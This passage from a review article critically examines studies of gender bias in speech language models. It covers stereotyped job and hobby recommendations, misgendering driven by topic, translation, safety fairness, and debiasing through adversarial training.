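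Another team's results are consistent with this. *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?* (Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely, 2025) reports separate figures for female and male voices on 285 items from *Spoken Stereoset*. Qwen2-Audio, whose encoder its developers adapted from Whisper's, chose the feminine continuation 148 times and the masculine one 122 times. LLaMA-Omni 8B chose the feminine continuation 108 times and the masculine one 97 times. Neither difference is statistically reliable, but a strong masculine bias from Whisper should have been visible in both models.

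Choi and colleagues also cite studies in which Whisper transcribed men more accurately. But Whisper has had higher error rates for women in some tests and for men in others, and a higher error rate for women wouldn't by itself make a model choose barbecues. The masculine forms in Microsoft's speech translators often came from text-translation models, which suggests another possible source of bias. Replacing only the encoder would be the decisive experiment, but Choi and colleagues found no suitable public models with a different encoder, and they list this as a limitation.

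### What multiple-choice scores leave out

Almost all of these results depend on a model choosing between a few written options, and their order can affect its choice. In *When Voice Matters*, Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025) gave Qwen2-Audio 732 items from *Spoken Stereoset*, half in female voices and half in male, with the options in random order. They varied the instructions and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

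With ordinary instructions, the model avoided the first option whatever it contained. Changing the labels from A, B and C to 1, 2 and 3 made no difference. When the researchers always put the stereotyped option in the same position, its score depended on which position that was. A model with this tendency will look less biased than it is if a test lists the stereotyped option first more often than the anti-stereotyped one. A model that preferred the first option would seem to lean masculine if the test usually listed masculine options first.

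Random order makes such effects cancel out on average, but the tendency was stronger for female voices. The distribution of answers differed significantly between female and male voices at all five temperatures. The effect was small, between 0.06 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). But *Spoken Stereoset* scores differ from 50 by only a point or two, so an effect this small could account for the difference.

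The wording of the instructions also affected the answers. In a second test with 60 items, a voice said something like "I'm going to be late", and the written question asked whether the doctor or the nurse was late. At the lowest temperature, the model gave the stereotyped answer a probability of 60% for male voices and 77% for female ones. Instructions to go against gender stereotypes lowered the figure for male voices to 43% but raised it for female voices to 83%. The written questions also contained "he" or "she", so the text alone could have produced these answers.

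*Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?* examines whether a model's behaviour on one multiple-choice test carries over to other tasks. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio, LTU-AS and LLaMA-Omni to choose the stereotyped, anti-stereotyped or neutral option on one test, leaving the encoders unchanged. They then gave the models a different multiple-choice test and requests for longer answers.

After training on *Spoken Stereoset* to choose anti-stereotyped options, Qwen2-Audio chose them for 99% of new items from the same test with female voices and 100% with male ones. On a second test, about occupations, its rate rose from 27% to 53% for male voices but only from 23% to 25% for female ones. After the same training, LTU-AS chose anti-stereotyped answers less often on the occupations test, with its rate falling from 37% to 30% for female voices and from 47% to 28% for male ones. LLaMA-Omni, trained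 on the occupations test to give neutral answers, rejected all the options in more than 70% of the *Spoken Stereoset* items.

The longer answers came from four requests (for emotional support, career advice, a promotion decision and a bedtime story), each spoken in 20 synthetic voices. A language model rated the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as leadership and emotional reassurance. Three people checked a sample and agreed with 86% of the ratings. Training on multiple-choice items had modest effects that varied by task, and some were in an unintended direction.

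These experiments show that training a model to pass a multiple-choice test is a poor way to make it fair elsewhere. Even after training on anti-stereotyped or neutral options, the models sometimes recommended nursing to female voices and administrative or leadership jobs in healthcare to male ones. The experiments are weaker evidence about whether test scores predict bias in longer answers for models that have not been trained on the test, because fine-tuning may teach a model little more than which kind of option to pick. Three models are also too few to show whether those with better scores write fairer answers.

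## Do speech language models answer women and men differently in realistic use?

Several speech language models describe women and men differently based on the voice alone, and some suggest different hobbies and purchases to them. The size of the difference depends heavily on the model and the task. Researchers found these differences by asking the models about the speaker and requesting free text, instead of using prepared multiple-choice items, whose results change with the order of the options. Few of the tests resemble an ordinary conversation, because in most of them the model receives a short recording on an unrelated subject and a written question.

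### Jobs and character traits

*Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (Holtermann, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,370 recordings of British and American English, 970 from real people and 400 with synthetic voices. Every recording of a woman was matched with one of a man with a similar accent saying the same words.

The model had to choose which of two words described the speaker better. Half of the 24 pairs were adjectives, such as "logical" and "emotional". The others were jobs in the same field, such as "lawyer" and "legal assistant", one held mostly by men in the United States and the other mostly by women. The bias score is a log odds ratio:

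score = ln [(men given the male-typed word × women given the female-typed word) / (women given the male-typed word × men given the female-typed word)]

A score of 0 means the voice made no difference, and a positive score means the choices followed the stereotype. If a model uses both kinds of word equally often overall, a score of 0.63 means it gives the female-typed word to 58% of women and 42% of men.

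Holtermann and colleagues tested whether voice input amplifies bias by giving four of the models the same words in written form, preceded by a typically female or male first name.

| Model | Jobs, voice | Jobs, text with name | Adjectives, voice | Adjectives, text with name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
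| GPT-4o Audio | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The conclusion that voice "systematically" amplifies discrimination holds for only three of the four models, which were clearly more biased with a voice than with a name. GPT-4o Audio was much less biased with a voice than with a name on jobs, and its small difference on adjectives was not reliable. OpenAI had built in a safeguard that made this model decline to state a speaker's gender, which may also have weakened its reaction to voices.

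The table compares the effect of a voice with that of a name, but people who type to a chatbot rarely begin with their name. For them, switching to speech adds a gender cue that was mostly absent, so the increase in practice could be larger than in the table.

Among the other four models, MERaLiON-1 had a small but reliable bias of 0.08 on both jobs and adjectives. MERaLiON-2, Voxtral and LLaMA-Omni2 had none, but Voxtral and LLaMA-Omni2 could hardly tell women from men. When asked for the speaker's gender, Voxtral was right for 53.5% of the recordings and LLaMA-Omni2 for 36%, compared with 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The LLaMA-Omni models that Choi and colleagues tested earlier gave women and men nearly the same answers, possibly because the models could not distinguish the voices. If so, a better version of the same model might well treat women and men differently.

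In the study's free-text task, a model received two recordings of the same words, one by a woman and one by a man. It had to write a short profile of each speaker, then assign each a role, such as leader or supporter, or a class, such as physics or humanities. In Gemini 2.5 Pro's profiles, the odds of "authoritative" and "analytical" were about ten times as high for men as for women. The odds of "engaging" and "collaborative" were five to six times as high for women as for men.

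For the roles, the score runs from −1 (always against the stereotype) to 1 (always with it). Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.54 when it had to assign one speaker a workshop on professional life and the other a workshop on home and family, meaning it made about three stereotyped decisions for every one against the stereotype. This design encourages stereotyping because the model must assign two roles to two people with only their voices to choose by. The score is good evidence of the associations a model has learned, but not of how often those associations affect users.

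### Changing the pitch

Holtermann and colleagues also sorted the recordings into eight equal groups by pitch. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the female-typed job for 50% of the lowest voices (84–104 Hz) and 68% of the highest (208–515 Hz). The other seven models also chose it more often for the highest voices than for the lowest, by 3 to 11 percentage points.

They then lowered the highest voices in steps, from a median of 219 Hz to 99 Hz, and repeated the adjective test. The share of female-typed adjectives fell more or less steadily in every model. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it fell from 61% for the unaltered high voices to 47%, the same as for naturally low voices.

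In all eight models, no significant difference remained between the lowered voices and the naturally low ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because for each model the researchers compared the low voices with whichever lowering step came closest to them. The software also shifted all frequencies together, which changed the resonances as well as the pitch, and even a shift too small to notice changed some results. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, such a shift raised the share of female-typed adjectives for the lowest voices from 25% to 34%, a larger change than the original gap between the lowest and highest voices. The researchers corrected for this by applying the same tiny shift to the comparison recordings. The experiment is good evidence that the sound of a voice causes the different answers, but it can't separate the effects of pitch and resonance.

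### Recommendations and stories

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *VIBE*, removed the answer options altogether. They gave 12 models recordings from CREMA-D, the dataset of acted emotions, in which every actor speaks the same 12 sentences. The written instructions asked for one of five things:

- three hobbies that the speaker might enjoy;
- a short story about an imaginary person;
- a luxury shop assistant's profile of the speaker as a customer;
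- a casting director's memo on the speaker as an actor;
- a personnel manager's assessment of the speaker as a job candidate.

Another language model then extracted attributes from each answer, such as a hobby, a job or a budget. A human checker agreed with 97% of a sample of 2,280 extracted attributes.

The bias measure is the total variation distance between the answers to women and the answers to men. With two groups, it simplifies to

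distance = ½ × sum over all answers of |women's percentage − men's percentage|

Suppose a model suggests cooking to 50% of women and 30% of men, yoga to 30% and 20%, and hiking to 20% and 50%. The differences are 20, 10 and 30 percentage points, and the distance is half their sum, or 30. This means that 30% of the suggestions to one group would have to change to match the other group's. A distance of 0 means both groups get the same mix of suggestions, and 100 means their suggestions don't overlap at all.

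| Model | Hobbies | Story | Shopping | Casting | Job candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 45.9 | 19.4 | 28.8 | 22.2 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 16.6 | 38.0 | 21.7 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 20.2 | 7.2 | 14.6 | 11.5 | 1.2 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 18.8 | 11.7 | 7.9 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Voxtral Mini | 4.9 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 6.5 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
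| Average of all 12 | 14.0 | 12.1 | 10.6 | 6.1 | 1.9 |

Hobby recommendations had the most bias on average, and assessments of job candidates had the least. DeSTA2.5-Audio more often suggested cooking, baking, yoga and meditation to women, and hiking, martial arts and playing an instrument to men. Its stories more often featured nurses, waitresses and librarians when the speaker was a woman, and mechanics and jazz musicians when the speaker was a man. The model scored 46 for hobbies, which by the definition above means that 54% of the two groups' answers overlap, although the paper describes them as barely overlapping.

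Lin and colleagues tested whether the differences could be due to chance by randomly reassigning whole speakers to the two groups 10,000 times. All 12 models had a statistically reliable gender difference on hobbies, stories, shopping and casting, but only five did on job candidates.

The low bias scores for job candidates are weak evidence of fair hiring. Most models rated everybody as moderately competent and assigned average pay, which is unsurprising after one short sentence that had nothing to do with a job. Lin and colleagues rightly warn that a model can get a low score by ignoring the speaker.

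The higher scores also call for caution. The measure counts every difference between answers to women and men as bias, including directing men to the menswear department. The instructions for the hobby task told the model to use the "implicit context from the audio", which comes close to asking it to consider the voice. The instructions for the story task told it to state the character's gender. A model could therefore score high by giving the character the speaker's gender and then applying stereotypes it learned from text, without linking voices to jobs directly. A real request would also contain more information about what the person wants, which would probably reduce the influence of the voice.

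### Spoken decisions

In Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations*, the speaker makes the request, which is closer to how people use these systems. A synthetic voice gives some background, such as work experience and a weakness, and asks whether the speaker is suitable for a job, an award or a task. The researchers produced the same text in female and male voices and compared how often the model said yes:

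unfairness = average over requests of |share of yes for women − share of yes for men|

The gender scores were 0.20 for GLM-4-Voice, 0.17 for Qwen2.5-Omni, 0.16 for GPT-4o Audio and 0.11 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The formula drops the direction of each difference, so the scores do not show whether women or men got more favourable decisions, or whether a model favoured one gender consistently. There is also no comparison between two voices of the same gender, so some of each score may be ordinary variation between voices.

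Wu and colleagues also compared the top ten recommendations for courses, entertainment and jobs, but those scores are hard to use. In the paper's text, GPT-4o Audio has larger gaps than Gemini, but the table shows the reverse. The printed formula also gives at most about 0.41 for a list of ten (45 ordered pairs divided by 110), yet the reported gender scores range from 0.38 to 0.79.

The last experiment took requests that the models had refused and let the speaker object for up to four more turns. GLM-4-Voice changed its answer for 91% of the requests in young men's voices and 84% of those in young women's, and Qwen2.5-Omni for 71% and 69%. For older men, the two models' figures were 95% and 88%, and the table has no column for older women. Without the number of requests behind these percentages, the gap between young women and young men is only suggestive.

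### When the topic contradicts the voice

A model can also err by ignoring the voice and guessing the speaker's gender from the topic. Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Voice or Stereotype?*, tested this in English, Spanish and Mandarin. For each language, they had a language model write 30 first-person passages, ten each on masculine-stereotyped, neutral and feminine-stereotyped topics. A trilingual volunteer checked that no word revealed the speaker's gender. A synthetic male voice and a synthetic female voice read each passage, which made 180 recordings. Two gender classifiers identified the intended gender in every recording, so the topic had not changed how female or male the voices sounded.

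The researchers first asked five models to repeat, reword, summarise or translate the passages aloud, then used pitch, resonances and the two classifiers to measure how feminine the output voice sounded. The topic made no reliable difference (pooled shift −0.018, with a margin of 0.020).

That result is almost no evidence about bias either way, because all five models answer in a fixed voice instead of imitating the speaker. If a man talks about nurseries and then about building sites, both replies are in the same voice, whatever the model has inferred about him. The three downloadable models could not have shifted, because the part that produces sound has only one voice. The two closed models, from OpenAI and Google, generate their chosen voice afresh each time, so it could have drifted in principle. Their voices shifted significantly in 4 of 44 comparisons, one of them against the stereotype,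 which is close to what chance would produce.

The useful test was to ask each model to say, in one word, whether the speaker sounded like a man or a woman. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers.

| Model | Topic and voice agree | Neutral topic | Clash, English | Clash, Spanish | Clash, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-audio | 2 | 29 | 100 | 85 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Live | 0 | 3 | 20 | 55 | 50 |
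| GLM-4-Voice | 36 | 48 | 55 | 44 | 75 |
| Kimi-Audio | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 3 | 27 | 50 | 20 | 20 |

OpenAI's model misgendered 90% of speakers when the topic was associated with the other gender, and 2% when it was associated with their own. Moving from a masculine topic to a neutral one, or from a neutral topic to a feminine one, multiplied the odds that the model answered "female" by 22. If a man's voice had a 20% chance of that answer on a neutral topic, it would have about an 85% chance on a feminine one. The effect of topic was statistically reliable in all five models.

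The topic influenced every model that Liu and colleagues tested but dominated only OpenAI's, so their conclusion that every model decides the speaker's gender from the content and not the voice is too strong. When topic and voice clashed, Kimi-Audio made no mistakes in English or Spanish, and Gemini was right for 80% of speakers in English. GLM-4-Voice was often wrong even when topic and voice agreed, which suggests that it recognises gender poorly. Holtermann and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o Audio reacted more to a name in the text than to a voice. A model that has learned not to judge gender from the voice may rely on the words when the instructions force it to answer.

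The same thing happened without a direct question. When asked for a one-sentence summary with "he" or "she", Step-Audio 2 mini wrote "she" in 26% of its summaries of masculine topics, 58% for neutral topics and 86% for feminine ones, although half of the speakers in each group had female voices. Gemini used "she" for nearly everyone who spoke on a feminine topic, including all the men. "He" and "she" sound the same in Mandarin, so a separate transcription service may have chosen the written pronoun in Gemini's Mandarin answers. In the rewording task, which kept the first person, only about 5% of answers contained a gendered pronoun, and in translation into English none did. The risk is therefore greatest in tasks such as meeting summaries and captions, where a system refers to the speaker in the third person.

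These tests overstate how often the error would occur in daily use because the researchers kept the most strongly stereotyped passages. Each language also had only one voice per gender and 20 clashing recordings, so the percentages for individual languages are rough.

### Misgendering in translation

Translating from English into Spanish, French or Italian can force a system to choose the speaker's gender, as with "I was born" in Italian. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci et al., 2025) examines how translation systems make this choice when only the voice reveals the speaker's gender.

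Their most accurate system chose the right form for 77–81% of feminine terms and 91–94% of masculine ones, depending on the language. Other systems, of a different design, were right for 39–50% of feminine terms and 73–77% of masculine ones. All the systems were trained on one public dataset, so the researchers could compare each choice with the training data, where masculine forms made up about 70% of the uses of the relevant words. Copying the more common form doesn't explain the results. When the best system produced a feminine word in Spanish, the masculine form was more common in the training data in 173 of 197 cases.

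Conti and colleagues then replaced the encoder's output with zeros, which leaves only what the system has learned about the target language. Without the sound, the system was strongly biased toward masculine forms. With the sound restored, it often overrode that bias. To find which sounds mattered, they masked small regions of the recording's spectrum and checked whether the translation changed gender. Masking at most 20% of the most influential regions reversed the choice in 37–47% of examples. In the most accurate system, those regions lay around words such as "I", and the two lowest resonances mattered more than pitch. This is a further reason to doubt that pitch alone explains why Holtermann and colleagues' models reacted to voices.

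The same system can therefore both default to the masculine and use the speaker's voice. The systems were small and made for translation, and the results may not carry over to general speech language models, whose training data are mostly secret.

### Evidence of equal treatment

Not every study finds a difference. In *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) built RedVox, a collection of harmful requests and stereotyped statements that volunteers recorded in English, French, Italian, Spanish and German. A language model rated the speech models' answers on a scale from safe to unsafe, with a level for harmless answers that misunderstood the request.

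Six of the eight models showed no significant difference between women and men. GPT-realtime-2 did worse for men (effect size 0.15), and Phi-4-multimodal did worse for women (0.14). An effect size of 0.15 means that, for a randomly chosen man and woman, the man's answer is worse 15 percentage points more often than the woman's is. Only 1.1% of GPT-realtime-2's answers were unsafe, but it misunderstood 9.9% of requests, so its gap probably reflects misunderstanding more than harmful content.

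Even these two differences are uncertain. Each volunteer recorded a different set of roughly 30 to 40 requests, so the men may have had harder ones. The test also compared individual answers rather than speakers, although all the recordings came from a few dozen people.

RedVox is reasonable evidence against the idea that speech models are generally less safe for one gender. VIBE supports the same conclusion, since models refused requests from women and men about equally often. These results are compatible with the findings on stereotypes, because a model can refuse dangerous requests from everyone and still recommend yoga to women and martial arts to men.

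The models in RedVox are also newer. Most of the results on jobs, recommendations and misgendering come from Gemini 2.5, GPT-4o Audio, Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemma 3n. By the time of RedVox, their developers had released Gemini 3.1, GPT-realtime-2, Qwen3-Omni and Gemma 4. None of the studies of stereotyping or misgendering described here covers Gemini 3.1 or GPT-realtime-2, so it is unknown whether the closed models have improved. Qwen3-Omni was less biased than Qwen2-Audio on Holtermann and colleagues' test with jobs and adjectives combined, scoring 0.24 compared with 0.40, but it still showed bias.

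### When should a model use the speaker's gender?

*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) treats tailoring an answer to the speaker's gender as appropriate only when the user explicitly asks for it. Two tests check whether models can do so on request. One uses health questions whose answers depend on biological sex. The other presents products that differ only in a label such as "Men's", and the model has to choose the one that matches the speaker's voice.

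The rule works well for matters of taste. Gender predicts some preferences on average, so a system that used it might guess right slightly more often. But it would also keep steering people towards things they don't like, without telling them why. Users can instead say what they like. In hiring, awards and pay, the speaker's gender has no legitimate use.

Medical questions are harder because the right answer can depend on sex even when the speaker hasn't asked for a personalised one. A haemoglobin level of 12.5 grams per decilitre, for example, is normal for most women but low for a man. Relying on the voice would still be a mistake, because the speaker may be transgender or may be asking about a husband or daughter. The model can avoid guessing by asking whose result it is or giving the thresholds for both sexes, which takes one sentence. Topic and voice are also likely to suggest different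 sexes in medical questions. If a man describes a lump in his breast, a model like OpenAI's gpt-audio might take him for a woman because most people associate the topic with women.

Translation is different because the grammar forces a choice of gender. The user's voice is a better guide than a masculine default, provided the user can correct the result. A system could also ask once and remember the answer.

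Users' attitudes are another reason for caution. Holtermann and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people in the United States, and 43.6% said they would avoid voice input if a chatbot inferred personal attributes such as gender and adjusted its answers. Among people who had never used a chatbot, 43% were firmly against using such a system, compared with 8% of daily users. Women were more reluctant than men. The question was hypothetical, and people often put up with more than they say they will, but inferring personal attributes without telling users could put off some of the people voice input is supposed to help.

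### Training a model to ignore gender

If gender is rarely needed, developers could remove it from the model. Al Ali, Libovický and Lauscher (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods*, tried this on Qwen2-Audio, Qwen3-Omni and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. They applied adversarial training to the speech encoder while training the model on ordinary audio tasks to preserve its other skills, using only 4,000 examples.

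Because some uses need to know the speaker's gender, they also built a second version of each model, meant to recognise gender without letting it influence unrelated answers. They trained it by distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the outputs of another. For ordinary tasks, it learned from the original model. For questions that invite a stereotype, such as what the speaker is doing in a kindergarten, it learned from the version without gender information.

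The table uses Holtermann and colleagues' score, with jobs and adjectives combined. The last column is a general test of audio understanding.

| Model | Version | Gender identified correctly | Stereotype score | Audio test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | Original | 81.5% | 0.40 | 42.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Gender removed | 46.0% | 0.10 | 46.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Distilled | 70.4% | 0.23 | 41.3% |
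| Qwen3-Omni | Original | 99.9% | 0.24 | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | Gender removed | 54.5% | 0.10 | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | Distilled | 99.9% | 0.22 | 76.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | Original | 96.4% | 0.25 | 75.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | Gender removed | 50.8% | 0.18 | 73.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | Distilled | 93.4% | 0.21 | 73.4% |

Removing gender information lowered the stereotype score in all three models, with little or no loss in audio understanding. This supports Holtermann and colleagues' suspicion that models stereotype speakers partly because they can recognise gender. Setting every voice to the same pitch reduced the audio understanding score more, by four to six points, and Qwen3-Omni still identified the gender of 66% of speakers correctly.

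Qwen2-Audio's score fell after the training, but the model did not become neutral. It gave the male-typed word to 55% of men and 45% of women before the training, and to 56% of men and 54% of women after it. It now treats women much more like men, the same masculine default that Choi and colleagues found in most of the LLaMA-Omni models.

The models did not really lose information about speakers' gender. Qwen3-Omni scored 54.5% by labelling almost every speaker female. Nemotron refused to answer for 37% of speakers but correctly identified the gender of 81% of the rest, so it had kept much of that information.

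To measure misgendering, Al Ali and colleagues asked the models to describe each speaker's voice and age, then counted the pronouns in the answers. After the training, Qwen2-Audio and Nemotron used the wrong pronoun more often, while Qwen3-Omni more often used no pronoun. A model that cannot recognise gender should say "they" or avoid pronouns, but the training did not reliably teach the models to do so.

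Distillation restored the original pronoun behaviour, but also much of the bias. Qwen2-Audio's score of 0.23 is well below 0.40, but the other two models improved by only 0.02 and 0.04. The researchers also picked the least biased of up to 80 saved versions of each model, using the same test they used for the reported results. For Qwen3-Omni and Nemotron, more than 80% of the saved versions were more biased than the original, so the small improvements may be due to chance.

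Al Ali and colleagues blame the training data, which favours short, confident answers and in places explicitly teaches stereotypes. One sample answer says a female voice gives a message a "nurturing and gentle tone". They estimate that about 15,000 carefully chosen examples would work better. A research group could produce that many, but nobody has yet tested whether it would be enough.
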